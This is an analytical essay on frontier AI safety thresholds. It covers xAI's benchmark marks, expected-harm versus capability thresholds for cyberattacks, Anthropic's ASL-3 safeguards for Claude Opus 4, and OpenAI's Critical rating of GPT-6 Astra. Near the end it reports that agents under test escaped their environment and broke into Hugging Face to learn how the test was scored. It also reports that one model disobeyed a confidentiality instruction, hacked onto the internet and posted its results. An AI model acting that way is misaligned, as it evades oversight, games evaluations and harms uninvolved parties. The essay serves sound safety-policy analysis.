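If a test has no pass mark, a developer can report a worrying score without having to act on it. The Grok 4.20 card states that the model does worse than humans on CloningScenarios, a set of difficult questions about genetic cloning, but its results table shows the model at 67% and humans at 60%. The statement was true of Grok 4.1, which scored 46%, and xAI seems to have carried it over. A pass mark set at the human level would have made this error much harder to miss.

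For cyberattacks, xAI reports in the card that the model had a 53% success rate on Cybench, up from 43% for Grok 4. xAI concludes that the model does not substantially increase risk because it "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities". By this reasoning, every developer could match the most dangerous model on the market without crossing a threshold.

The tests also changed. Grok 4.20 scored 27% on what xAI calls a modified version of MASK. The table of contents of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, published under the company's newer name, lists a test called "MASK-Rectified". xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes a correction to its MASK result, made five days after the card's date. There may be good technical reasons for all of this, but a limit of 1 in 2 has a clear meaning only if the version of the test is fixed.

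In its framework of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) kept both marks but replaced its own definition of catastrophe, which began at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, with the one in Californian law. The next version, which took effect on 30 June 2026, removed both marks and every named benchmark (xAI, 2026). It is firmer in one respect, because xAI "will only proceed" with developing or releasing a model if it finds the risks acceptable. However, it gives no values for the risk tiers and safety margins it mentions, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The old marks were poor enough that removing them probably did little direct harm, but outsiders could use them to show that a model had failed, and they have no way to show that xAI has misjudged which risks are acceptable.

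### Capability and outcome in cyber thresholds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) looks for minimum thresholds that every developer could share. It begins by comparing what three leading companies had written about cyberattacks.

| Company and level | What crosses the threshold | Type | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | Outcome | A world without generative AI |
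| OpenAI, April 2025, High | Automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Capability | None stated |
| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical | Building working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or carrying out novel attacks from only a high-level goal | Capability | None stated |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No threshold; the previous policy had left it undecided | None | None |

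A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The table omits OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document with its own risk tiers for cyber offence.

OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do in a test, while Google DeepMind's concerns how much harm follows in the world. That harm also depends on who can use the model, how many of them want to attack someone, and how good the defences are. A very capable model that never leaves the laboratory could cross OpenAI's High threshold and add almost no expected harm. A much weaker model used by a million fraudsters could add a lot of expected harm without crossing that threshold.

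Google DeepMind's wording resembles a risk threshold with the number left out, because it never says how much harm counts as severe.

Anterola and colleagues judge that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, so a common minimum is feasible at that level. They see no way to agree one yet at OpenAI's Critical level, because the other two companies have no equivalent. They also report that when two capable models appeared in April 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on a simulated network attack, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold and so required no precautions, though the company could still choose to take them.

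### Attempts, success and harm

To compare the two kinds of threshold, Anterola and colleagues convert capability into expected harm. For each type of attack,

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

AI's contribution is expected harm with the model minus expected harm without it, added up over all types of attack.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on mid-sized companies, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. Expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, expected harm rises to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million. The extra attempts alone would add $50 million, as would the higher success rate alone. The remaining $25 million arises because the higher success rate also applies to the extra attempts.

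How much of this harm occurs also depends on how the developer releases the model. The researchers multiply AI's contribution by a number that depends on who can get access, how much of the model's ability survives the safeguards, how fast attackers can work, how often monitoring fails, and how much leaks out by other routes. This multiplier is 1 for a public API, an interface that lets anyone's software send requests to the model, and 2 for open weights, because anyone can copy the model and strip out its safeguards.

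The table below applies the multipliers for organised criminal groups to the invented example. The last column gives the researchers' totals across all types of attacker for a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

| Release condition | Multiplier | Invented example | Researchers' yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $250 million | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $125 million | $67.9 billion |
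| Public API with safety filters | 0.55 | $69 million | $39.3 billion |
| Access for vetted customers | 0.009 | $1.1 million | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | About 0 | Below $0.01 billion |

The researchers assume that vetting cuts exposure to 0.1% for low-skilled criminals but only to 9% for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

This is the most useful part of the expected-harm model, because a developer can use it to calculate how effective its access controls would have to be. A capability threshold doesn't allow this, since it treats an AI model the same whoever can use it. To bring expected harm from $67.9 billion a year to below $1 billion, controls would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of a public API's, and an auditor could then test whether they do.

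### How one assumption moves the result

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the $67.9 billion is an illustration. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this total among ten types of attack, then estimate the effects of AI and the release multipliers largely from their own judgement.

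For example, they assume 50,000 ransomware attacks a year on large organisations, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They assume that AI adds 5,000 attempts with a 60% success rate, which adds $12 billion. The 60% comes from Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten trials. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers multiply the success rates of the separate steps and get 8.4% for the same quantity. They note this sevenfold gap but don't resolve it.

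Several other assumptions move the total a great deal:

- With a starting estimate of $100 billion for global cybercrime, the total falls to $13.6 billion. With $1 trillion, it rises to $135.8 billion.
- The model gives AI no credit for helping defenders. If better defence cancelled half of the harm from the two least skilled tiers of attacker, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.
- The calculation counts only the additional attempts. In the invented example, this method would give $75 million instead of $125 million, because it leaves out the existing attackers' improvement from 2% to 3%. Extending the assumed improvement to existing attackers in the three lower tiers would add about $96.5 billion and more than double the headline figure.

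All of these totals are far above $1 billion, so the researchers are confident that the harm from public access exceeds their reference level. But the comparison is awkward, because they take that level from Californian law, where it applies to damage from a single incident, and compare it with a yearly total made up mostly of small frauds. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, common malware and similar crimes by the less skilled tiers.

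A more serious problem is that the method still gives an expected harm of about $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the simulated network attack. Raising the success rate from zero to six in ten adds only $18 billion. A limit of $1 billion would therefore have ruled out public access to models that the researchers place below the dangerous level of ability. Either ordinary chatbots were already far too harmful to release or the estimates for common crime are much too high, and the method gives no way to tell which.

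The researchers avoid this problem by basing their proposed cyber threshold only on the network test. A model would trigger stronger safeguards if it completed all 32 steps of the attack even once, within a fixed computing budget and with the same supporting software in every trial. GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten trials, and Claude Opus 4.6 in none of ten. Two outsiders with the same results would almost certainly agree on whether a model had crossed the threshold.

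The researchers require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that a single lucky run cannot decide the result, but with the interval they chose, one success is always enough. This errs on the side of caution, which is reasonable. The larger danger is a false pass, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all ten trials. The number of trials therefore matters as much as the rule, and the researchers rightly want it fixed in advance.

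### No number for biology, and a speed limit for AI research

For biological weapons, the researchers found no defensible number. They divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it, and evading detection. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so one very hard stage keeps the total low. If an attacker has several routes through a stage, the chance of getting through is higher than for any single route. For example, three independent routes that each work 10% of the time give about a 27% chance that at least one works.

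They argue that help with planning matters little while the physical stages remain hard. Their formula only partly supports this. Because it multiplies the chances of success at each stage, tripling the chance at any stage, easy or hard, triples the total. Help with planning is harmless only if planning was already easy without AI, or if the total would still be tolerable after tripling.

The larger obstacle is the lack of evidence about sophisticated biological attacks. They have almost no modern record, so estimates of how often people try, how often they succeed and how many would die all depend on expert judgement. Cyberattacks happen constantly, so researchers can correct a bad estimate against breach reports. No existing test of biological risk combines coverage of the whole chain, room for models to improve and independent validation. The researchers therefore describe only what a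 future threshold might look like. It could apply when AI doubles the chance of success at the 90th percentile of simulations based on expert estimates, provided that the help comes at the physical bottlenecks.

Automated AI research has no particular route to harm, so the researchers set its threshold by the speed of AI progress, at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. OpenAI's threshold is similar, a fivefold speed-up for several months, while Anthropic's is a doubling for a year. On simple assumptions, the researchers' threshold is equivalent to Anthropic's, because three months at five times the normal pace gives twelve extra months of progress, and so does a year at twice the normal pace. Google DeepMind's phrase "substantially accelerating" is loose enough to fit either.

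The pace is the gain in score between two of a company's models divided by the time between them. The score comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Mythos Preview scored 161 about 134 days later. That is about 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. It did exceed the doubled pace in Anthropic's threshold, but over about four months rather than a full year.

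This test is specific, and anyone with the scores can repeat the calculation. But a company could lower its measured pace by delaying a release, since the same 16 points over twice the time would halve the result. The index also doesn't show whether AI caused the acceleration or the company bought more computers. The researchers call the test conservative, and a minimum that every company should accept, because it measures progress made before the newest model could contribute. But if conservatism means acting early, the test is the opposite of conservative, because progress must run at five times the trend for three months before anyone has to respond.

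### Whether developers should quantify

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes a middle position, which Anterola and colleagues follow. It recommends expected harm as the basic measure for misuse, and would use it to help set capability thresholds but not as the sole basis for each release decision. The uncertain estimate is then used once, in public and before a launch is at stake.

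Other industries set numerical tolerances. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Britain's safety regulator has long treated a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that an industry may normally impose on a member of the public. SaferAI found no comparable figure in any AI developer's framework. Aircraft engineers can calculate a one-in-a-billion failure rate from the measured failure rates of many components, even though nobody observes it directly. xAI's 2025 frameworks also contrasted AI with aerospace, arguing that a developer cannot foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model.

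The Frontier Model Forum bases its case for qualitative thresholds on this weakness. If nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, a description of the dangerous outcome lets specialists weigh all the evidence, including evidence that no benchmark measures. But this is a weak reason to avoid numbers altogether, because the network test and the speed test don't require estimating that probability and are much clearer than words like "severe" or "substantial".

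The multiplier for vetted customers shows how false precision could invite gaming. On the researchers' central figures, vetted access adds $0.32 billion a year, below the $1 billion limit. If vetting let through a little over three times as much as they assume, the figure would exceed the limit. They have no measurements for this multiplier, so a developer that wanted to release a model could pick a favourable value and present the result as a calculation. The obvious protection is for someone other than the developer to choose the value, or at least measure it.

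xAI's marks show that a number can also be precise and undemanding. They were more specific than most of what other developers had published, but a model could pass while lying on nearly half of the questions, and xAI reportedly released one that failed. The network test is better on both counts, because it is just as easy to check and a single completed attack is enough to trigger it. It has no binding force yet, since no developer has adopted it and no regulator can require it.

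## Claude Opus 4: safeguards applied before a threshold was shown to be crossed

A threshold determines what a developer must do only if tests show clearly whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's framework set a threshold, called CBRN-3, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model above the threshold needed a stronger set of safeguards, the ASL-3 Standard. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, on 22 May 2025, it did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold, but it applied the safeguards because its tests could not rule this out.

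In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo called the release the policy's first real test. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under the baseline level 2 safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires the company to show that a model is far enough below the threshold. If it cannot, it will "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether the evidence is good enough.

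### The trial behind the decision

The most direct evidence came from a controlled trial that Anthropic describes in the model's system card. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a version of Claude that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

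Anthropic compared the model with the internet because that was the easiest alternative for a would-be attacker. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* listed Anthropic as the only one of seven developers with a human uplift trial.

| Group | Average score | Uplift over control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
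| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below both levels, and every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. Anthropic still judged the result too close to the lower level to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards.

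This was a sensible reading of a small trial. Anthropic does not explain what the ±13% measures. If it is the spread of individual scores in groups of nine, there is roughly a 30% chance that the true uplift was above 2.8 and a well under 1% chance that it was above 5. If it is a 95% confidence interval, the chances are about 36% and 3%. Either way, a slightly different set of participants could easily have moved the result above 2.8.

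The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4 times, which is below the upper level. Anthropic also offered an alternative upper level, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was also out of reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. With this control group, the trial could suggest that a model was safe but had almost no way to show that one was dangerous. An outsider who saw only the two levels would have thought the test more demanding than it was.

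Anthropic also ran several other biology tests, most of them with levels set in advance.

| Test | Level for concern | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks, done by the model with tools | Below 50% rules out the need for ASL-3; above 80% indicates it | 83% on one task, 72% on the other |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it, as was the previous model |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Better on 17 of 33 |
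| Designing DNA orders that evade screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | No design did both |
| Four general laboratory-biology tests | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Interviews by biosecurity specialists | None fixed | Substantially more risk at some stages, with critical errors at others |

These results were mixed. Opus 4 scored above the level for concern on one virology task, but well below the level set for the weapons questions, on which it did slightly worse than its predecessor. A developer that wanted to avoid the safeguards could have built a respectable case from the weapons questions, the DNA-screening test and the general laboratory tests. But Anthropic's rule required the company to show that the model was safe, and mixed results were not enough to show that.

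Anthropic applied the rule less strictly to Claude Sonnet 4. The model scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, within the middle range that Anthropic itself had set for further evaluation. The uplift trial also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one released. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold and released it with level 2 safeguards. It planned further tests but did not expect them to change the decision. The conclusion may well have been right, but the evidence for it was weaker than one would expect given the burden of proof.

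### What the safeguards did

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided to prepare the safeguards after its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, improved on some weapons-related tests. The company wanted them ready before it needed them, and it expected the first version to have faults.

The main safeguard against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous answers as Claude produces them. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited requests, clearly harmless requests, and legitimate requests on related subjects. Slower monitoring systems look for attacks that the classifiers missed, and outside hackers earn rewards for finding such attacks. When someone finds a new attack, Anthropic has a language model generate many variations on it and trains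 a classifier to recognise them. Legitimate researchers can apply for exemptions from some of the blocking.

The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards on many different questions. Anthropic's specialists had advised that building a weapon would take long, repeated help from a model, so one leaked fact matters much less than a universal jailbreak. This focus is reasonable, but it makes success harder to define. The policy requires Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse but, according to a footnote, sets no number of testing hours or pass mark. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

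Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, though it called its first version of this control preliminary. If the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second, copying them out would take more than eleven days, which would give the security team time to notice.

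Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* adds that the company may remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concludes that Opus 4 is below the threshold. This option makes it easier to act early. A developer can switch off an unnecessary classifier but cannot take back help a model has already given or recover stolen weights.

### How much doubt should be enough

A simple rule shows why a developer might act on a small probability. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Let M be the cost of missing this, and F the cost of a false alarm, meaning safeguards for a model that did not need them. Waiting has an expected cost of p × M, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Acting is cheaper when

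p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once p exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. The trigger rises to about 17% if a miss is only five times as bad, and falls to 0.2% if it is 500 times as bad.

The rule is hard to apply to the uplift trial. If an uplift above 2.8 counts as crossing the threshold, the chance of a crossing was about a third and the rule clearly favours acting. If only an uplift above 5 counts, the chance was either well under 1%, which is below the 2% trigger, or about 3%, which is above it, depending on what Anthropic meant by ±13%. This calculation covers only chance variation in who took part. The larger doubt is whether a written plan is good evidence of what someone could do in a laboratory, and nobody has measured a probability for that.

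The rule also assumes that safeguards work perfectly. If they prevent only half the harm, the benefit of acting falls and the trigger rises from 2% to nearly 4%. That is still low, so the fact that safeguards are imperfect is a weak argument for waiting.

More seriously, the calculation omits who bears the losses. The developer bears most of the losses from a false alarm, through extra computing, annoyed customers and delay, while the public bears most of the losses from a miss. A company that counted only a tenth of the public's losses would treat M as 5 instead of 50 and wait until the probability reached 17%, and it could do so while sincerely believing it was being careful. This is a good reason to set the trigger in advance, and an even stronger reason to have someone other than the developer set it.

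The rule also treats each decision separately, although repeated false alarms make the next one harder to defend inside a company, and customers may move to a rival with fewer restrictions. It ignores the option of waiting a month for better tests. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for governments, which may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. For a single model, the developer can often avoid the choice by keeping the model in the laboratory during testing, at a mainly commercial cost.

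### Leaving room for the next model

Even a very low trigger fails if a model can score well below it on one test and become dangerous before the next. A safety buffer therefore has to cover growth in the model's abilities between tests, as well as gains from better prompting and tools.

Suppose the length of task that a developer's models can complete doubles every four months, and danger begins at ten-hour tasks. Between quarterly tests, task length grows by 2^(3/4), or about 1.7 times. A model that manages six-hour tasks today would pass, but its successor three months later could manage ten. To allow for this growth, the developer would have to set its trigger just below six hours. If better tools could also let the same model complete tasks 1.5 times as long, the trigger would have to be about four hours. With that same allowance for tools but tests every six months, it would have to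 be about 2.4 hours.

Anthropic's first policy had a buffer of this kind, set at six times the effective compute. In October 2024 the company dropped the fixed figure and lengthened the interval for accumulated improvements from three months to six. According to the version 2.2 changelog, the three-month schedule had pushed teams to run tests frequently when they should have been improving them, and the science of testing was too immature to show how large a buffer should be. These are fair objections to the sixfold figure. But a longer interval needs a larger buffer, and Anthropic replaced the fixed figure with informal forecasts of how much a model would improve. A large jump in effective compute would still trigger an earlier test, so the change is less risky than it appears.

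The uplift trial gives some idea of how quickly a comfortable margin can disappear. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released about three months before Opus 4, had an uplift of 1.53 on the updated rubric. Opus 4's was 2.53, about 1.65 times as high, and a further 11% rise would have taken it past 2.8, the highest level Anthropic considered acceptable. Two models don't establish a trend, and Opus was the larger type of model, but a developer that waited for Opus 4's successor to clearly fail the test would have had very little time to build a hundred security controls.

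Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework builds in the buffer by giving its early-warning tests an alert threshold below its capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. The alert is meant to go off when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks in 2025. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level, and responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

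An alert threshold therefore gives a developer time to prepare safeguards, while Anthropic's rule requires the safeguards to be in place as soon as the company can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. The alert requires less work from the developer, so it is easier to set at a low level of capability. It is less cautious if preparation is slow, because the model may already be on sale while the developer is still building the safeguards.

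Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, proposes setting the trigger even earlier, at precursory capabilities, which are the components that a dangerous ability requires. For the invented developer worried about water plants, these might include mapping an unfamiliar network, finding a flaw in control software, and staying hidden from its operators. A model would probably acquire some of these before it could take over a plant, and each is easier to test than the whole attack. Pistillo wants standards bodies to agree on one list for the whole industry, so that outsiders could compare companies. He suggests the Frontier Model Forum could start with a preliminary version.

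A shared list would make frameworks more specific, because companies now describe the same danger in different words. The difficulty is deciding which safeguards each component should trigger. Defenders also need to find flaws in software, so a developer that imposed heavy safeguards at the first sign of this ability would restrict many useful models. A component can also turn out to matter less than people thought. Anthropic's first policy required level 3 safeguards for models that showed certain early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. In 2024 the company decided that these abilities did not justify such safeguards and made the threshold a checkpoint that prompts more tests.

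Checkpoints are probably the best use of precursors. Version 2.2 has one for automated AI research, which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would then begin testing for the full threshold and aim to have its ASL-3 security ready or nearly ready, and little effort would be wasted if the alarm were false.

### A narrower security standard

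The same release also gives reason to doubt Anthropic's caution. Version 2.2 of its policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch of Opus 4, and reduced the ASL-3 Standard's security requirements.

The standard is meant to keep the weights safe from most attackers, including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and employees. It had already excluded determined attacks by states. Among insiders, the earlier version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excludes every insider working for a state, and also every "sophisticated" insider. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. This definition depends entirely on access, not on skill, so it could cover an ordinary engineer.

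Anthropic called this "a minor revision". Critics replied that nobody outside the company could tell how minor it was, because Anthropic had not disclosed how many employees had such access. If most of its technical staff had it, the standard no longer covered the people best placed to steal the weights. The exclusion also weakens protection against outsiders, since criminal hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account.

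Anthropic argued that theft was not a large part of the risk from amateurs seeking weapons, and that the dangers at its first threshold for automated AI research did not depend on theft. The first argument has some force, because a lone amateur with an undergraduate degree is unlikely to recruit an Anthropic engineer. But other people might steal the weights for commercial reasons and then sell or publish them, which would let amateurs use them. In its own report on the safeguards, Anthropic also warns that stolen weights would allow "persistent and unfettered access" of the kind that makes its weapons scenario possible, which is hard to reconcile with the view that theft matters little.

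Under the policy, Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 Standard, or use interim measures that gave the same assurance, once it could not rule out the threshold. If it reached that point before 14 May without meeting the older standard or using such measures, it would have been in breach until it changed the text. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened. Anthropic may have complied throughout, for example by keeping the weights on an isolated network for a few days, or it may have met the older standard and found it too burdensome to maintain.

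Anthropic's practice may also exceed what its standard requires. Requiring a second person to approve access to the weights protects against many dishonest employees, whether or not the standard requires it, and the company said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. It also published the change and kept a log of it, which several rivals had not done when they weakened their frameworks. Still, a company that revises a standard just before it has to meet it cannot expect outsiders to assume it had good reasons. A simple rule that weakened requirements don't apply to models already in testing would have avoided the problem.

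### Whether the trigger came too early

Opus 4 may not have needed the safeguards. Soon after the release, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether tests like Anthropic's measure a model's potential to help amateurs make weapons. Anthropic concedes much of the point in the system card, describing trials based on written plans as much weaker evidence than real-world attempts, which also depend on materials, persistence and practical skill. It was unsure how much the need for hands-on skill would hold an amateur back. The trial also lasted two days, while the threshold concerns an attacker with funding and up to a year.

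*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* provided better evidence in 2026, from a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. In the trial, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble the steps of producing a virus. Some could use language models from about the time of Opus 4, and the rest had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without.

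Those percentages represent only about four people in one group and five in the other, so they don't show that the models were no help. A rough 95% interval puts the success rate with models between about a fifth of the internet group's rate and about 2.8 times it, so the trial cannot exclude a substantial benefit or a substantial handicap. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that this group had about 1.4 times the success on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

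Models of mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help in the laboratory, and less than the written plans suggested. That makes it more likely that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it does not make the decision a mistake, because a developer that acts at a 2% probability should expect most of its alarms to be false. The decision was a mistake only if the safeguards were far more burdensome than Anthropic thought. Its early tests suggested a moderate increase in computing costs and some wrongly blocked questions, though it published no estimate of the total burden.

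The laboratory trial is also weak evidence about newer models. A stronger model might give better advice when an experiment fails, which is where a novice most needs help, and people may become better at using models. But if novices mainly lack manual skill or patience, better answers will help less. Nobody has published a comparable trial with models released in 2026, so the 5.2% figure will become less useful with each new release.

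Other developers have also acted before a threshold was shown to be crossed. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. OpenAI has also classified models as a precaution.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that ended its commitment to pause. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), moves its notes on safety levels to an appendix. The company now treats help with novel chemical and biological weapons as a separate threshold, CB-2. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that neither model had crossed CB-2, but found that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This finding is much more serious than the one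 that triggered ASL-3 a year earlier, which concerned amateurs whose plans all contained critical failures.

Because Anthropic applied the safeguards early, it had about a year to run and repair its classifiers before it reported an ability of that kind. This is the strongest practical argument for conservatism. However, Anthropic's caution was less binding than the release suggested. The rule required Anthropic to act when in doubt, but it also let Anthropic decide how much doubt was warranted about Sonnet 4 and narrow the security standard a week before it took effect.

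## GPT-6 Astra: the first model at OpenAI's Critical level

Anthropic had safeguards running when it released Claude Opus 4, but a model can also do harm while its developer is still training and testing it. The top level of OpenAI's framework, called Critical, is for models dangerous enough to need safeguards at that stage. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at this level for the first time when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later. By then, other OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems during a test.

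### What High and Critical require

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High capability significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent". In practice, the two levels differ mainly in when safeguards must be in place.

| | High (cybersecurity) | Critical (cybersecurity) |
|---|---|---|
| During development | Security controls, plus safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, whatever the release plans |
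| Before release | Safeguards against misuse that sufficiently minimise the risk | The same test, for a more dangerous model |
| If no standard exists yet | Does not arise | "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified one |
| Published standard | An appendix of required security practices and example safeguards | None |

OpenAI understandably left the Critical standard blank in April 2025, since nobody knew what such a model would look like, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" a standard and judged that the safeguards are good enough. Writing a standard with no content would therefore not end the halt. But OpenAI doesn't have to publish the standard or show it to anyone, so an outsider could not tell when the halt should end.

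At both levels, the internal advisory group weighs the test results using "holistic judgment", and the chief executive or a delegate still makes the final decision. That person also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, which makes the group less independent than its role suggests.

### Agents under test break into Hugging Face

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it applied that level to its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution. Critics later accused OpenAI of breaching its own framework over that release. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for its legal duties, in which it still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it managed the most serious risks.

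In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated environment. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both running without their usual guardrails. They broke into a database containing the test's answers, which belonged to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents (copies of a model working on their own with tools) had joined the attack. It judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

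OpenAI disclosed a different failure the day before it announced this one. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks because the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. Transformer reports that this model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results publicly.

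The Hugging Face break-in fell far short of what the framework calls severe harm, but it was a real attack on a company that had no part in the test. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and cited the break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good attempts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that this monitoring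 did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

### How OpenAI read the threshold

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was not involved in the break-in. The test results were only a few days old, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the conclusion to the night before.

Anthropic's rule for Opus 4 treated a threshold as crossed if doubt remained. OpenAI's framework has no such rule, although it requires extra safeguards during development for a model "forecasted to reach" the Critical level. OpenAI therefore acted a little earlier than the framework clearly required.

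A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, develop working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can carry out novel attacks given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence that settled whether Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. That score alone wasn't enough, because the Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws and Astra might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a newer test set from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

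Experts then gave Astra harder targets. It built a complete attack on a hardened browser, which could take effect when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to get from an ordinary account to full control.

This is strong evidence of ability, but it does not perfectly fit the threshold's wording. The published examples cover a browser engine, one browser and one operating system, and whether that counts as "many" critical systems is debatable. OpenAI's summary of the threshold is also looser than the original, because a model could exploit flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step" and still get occasional human help.

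A developer that wanted to avoid the designation could have argued over each of these phrases. To its credit, OpenAI interpreted all of them cautiously. But two outsiders with the same results might well have disagreed about whether the model met the threshold, so the threshold is less specific than its technical language suggests.

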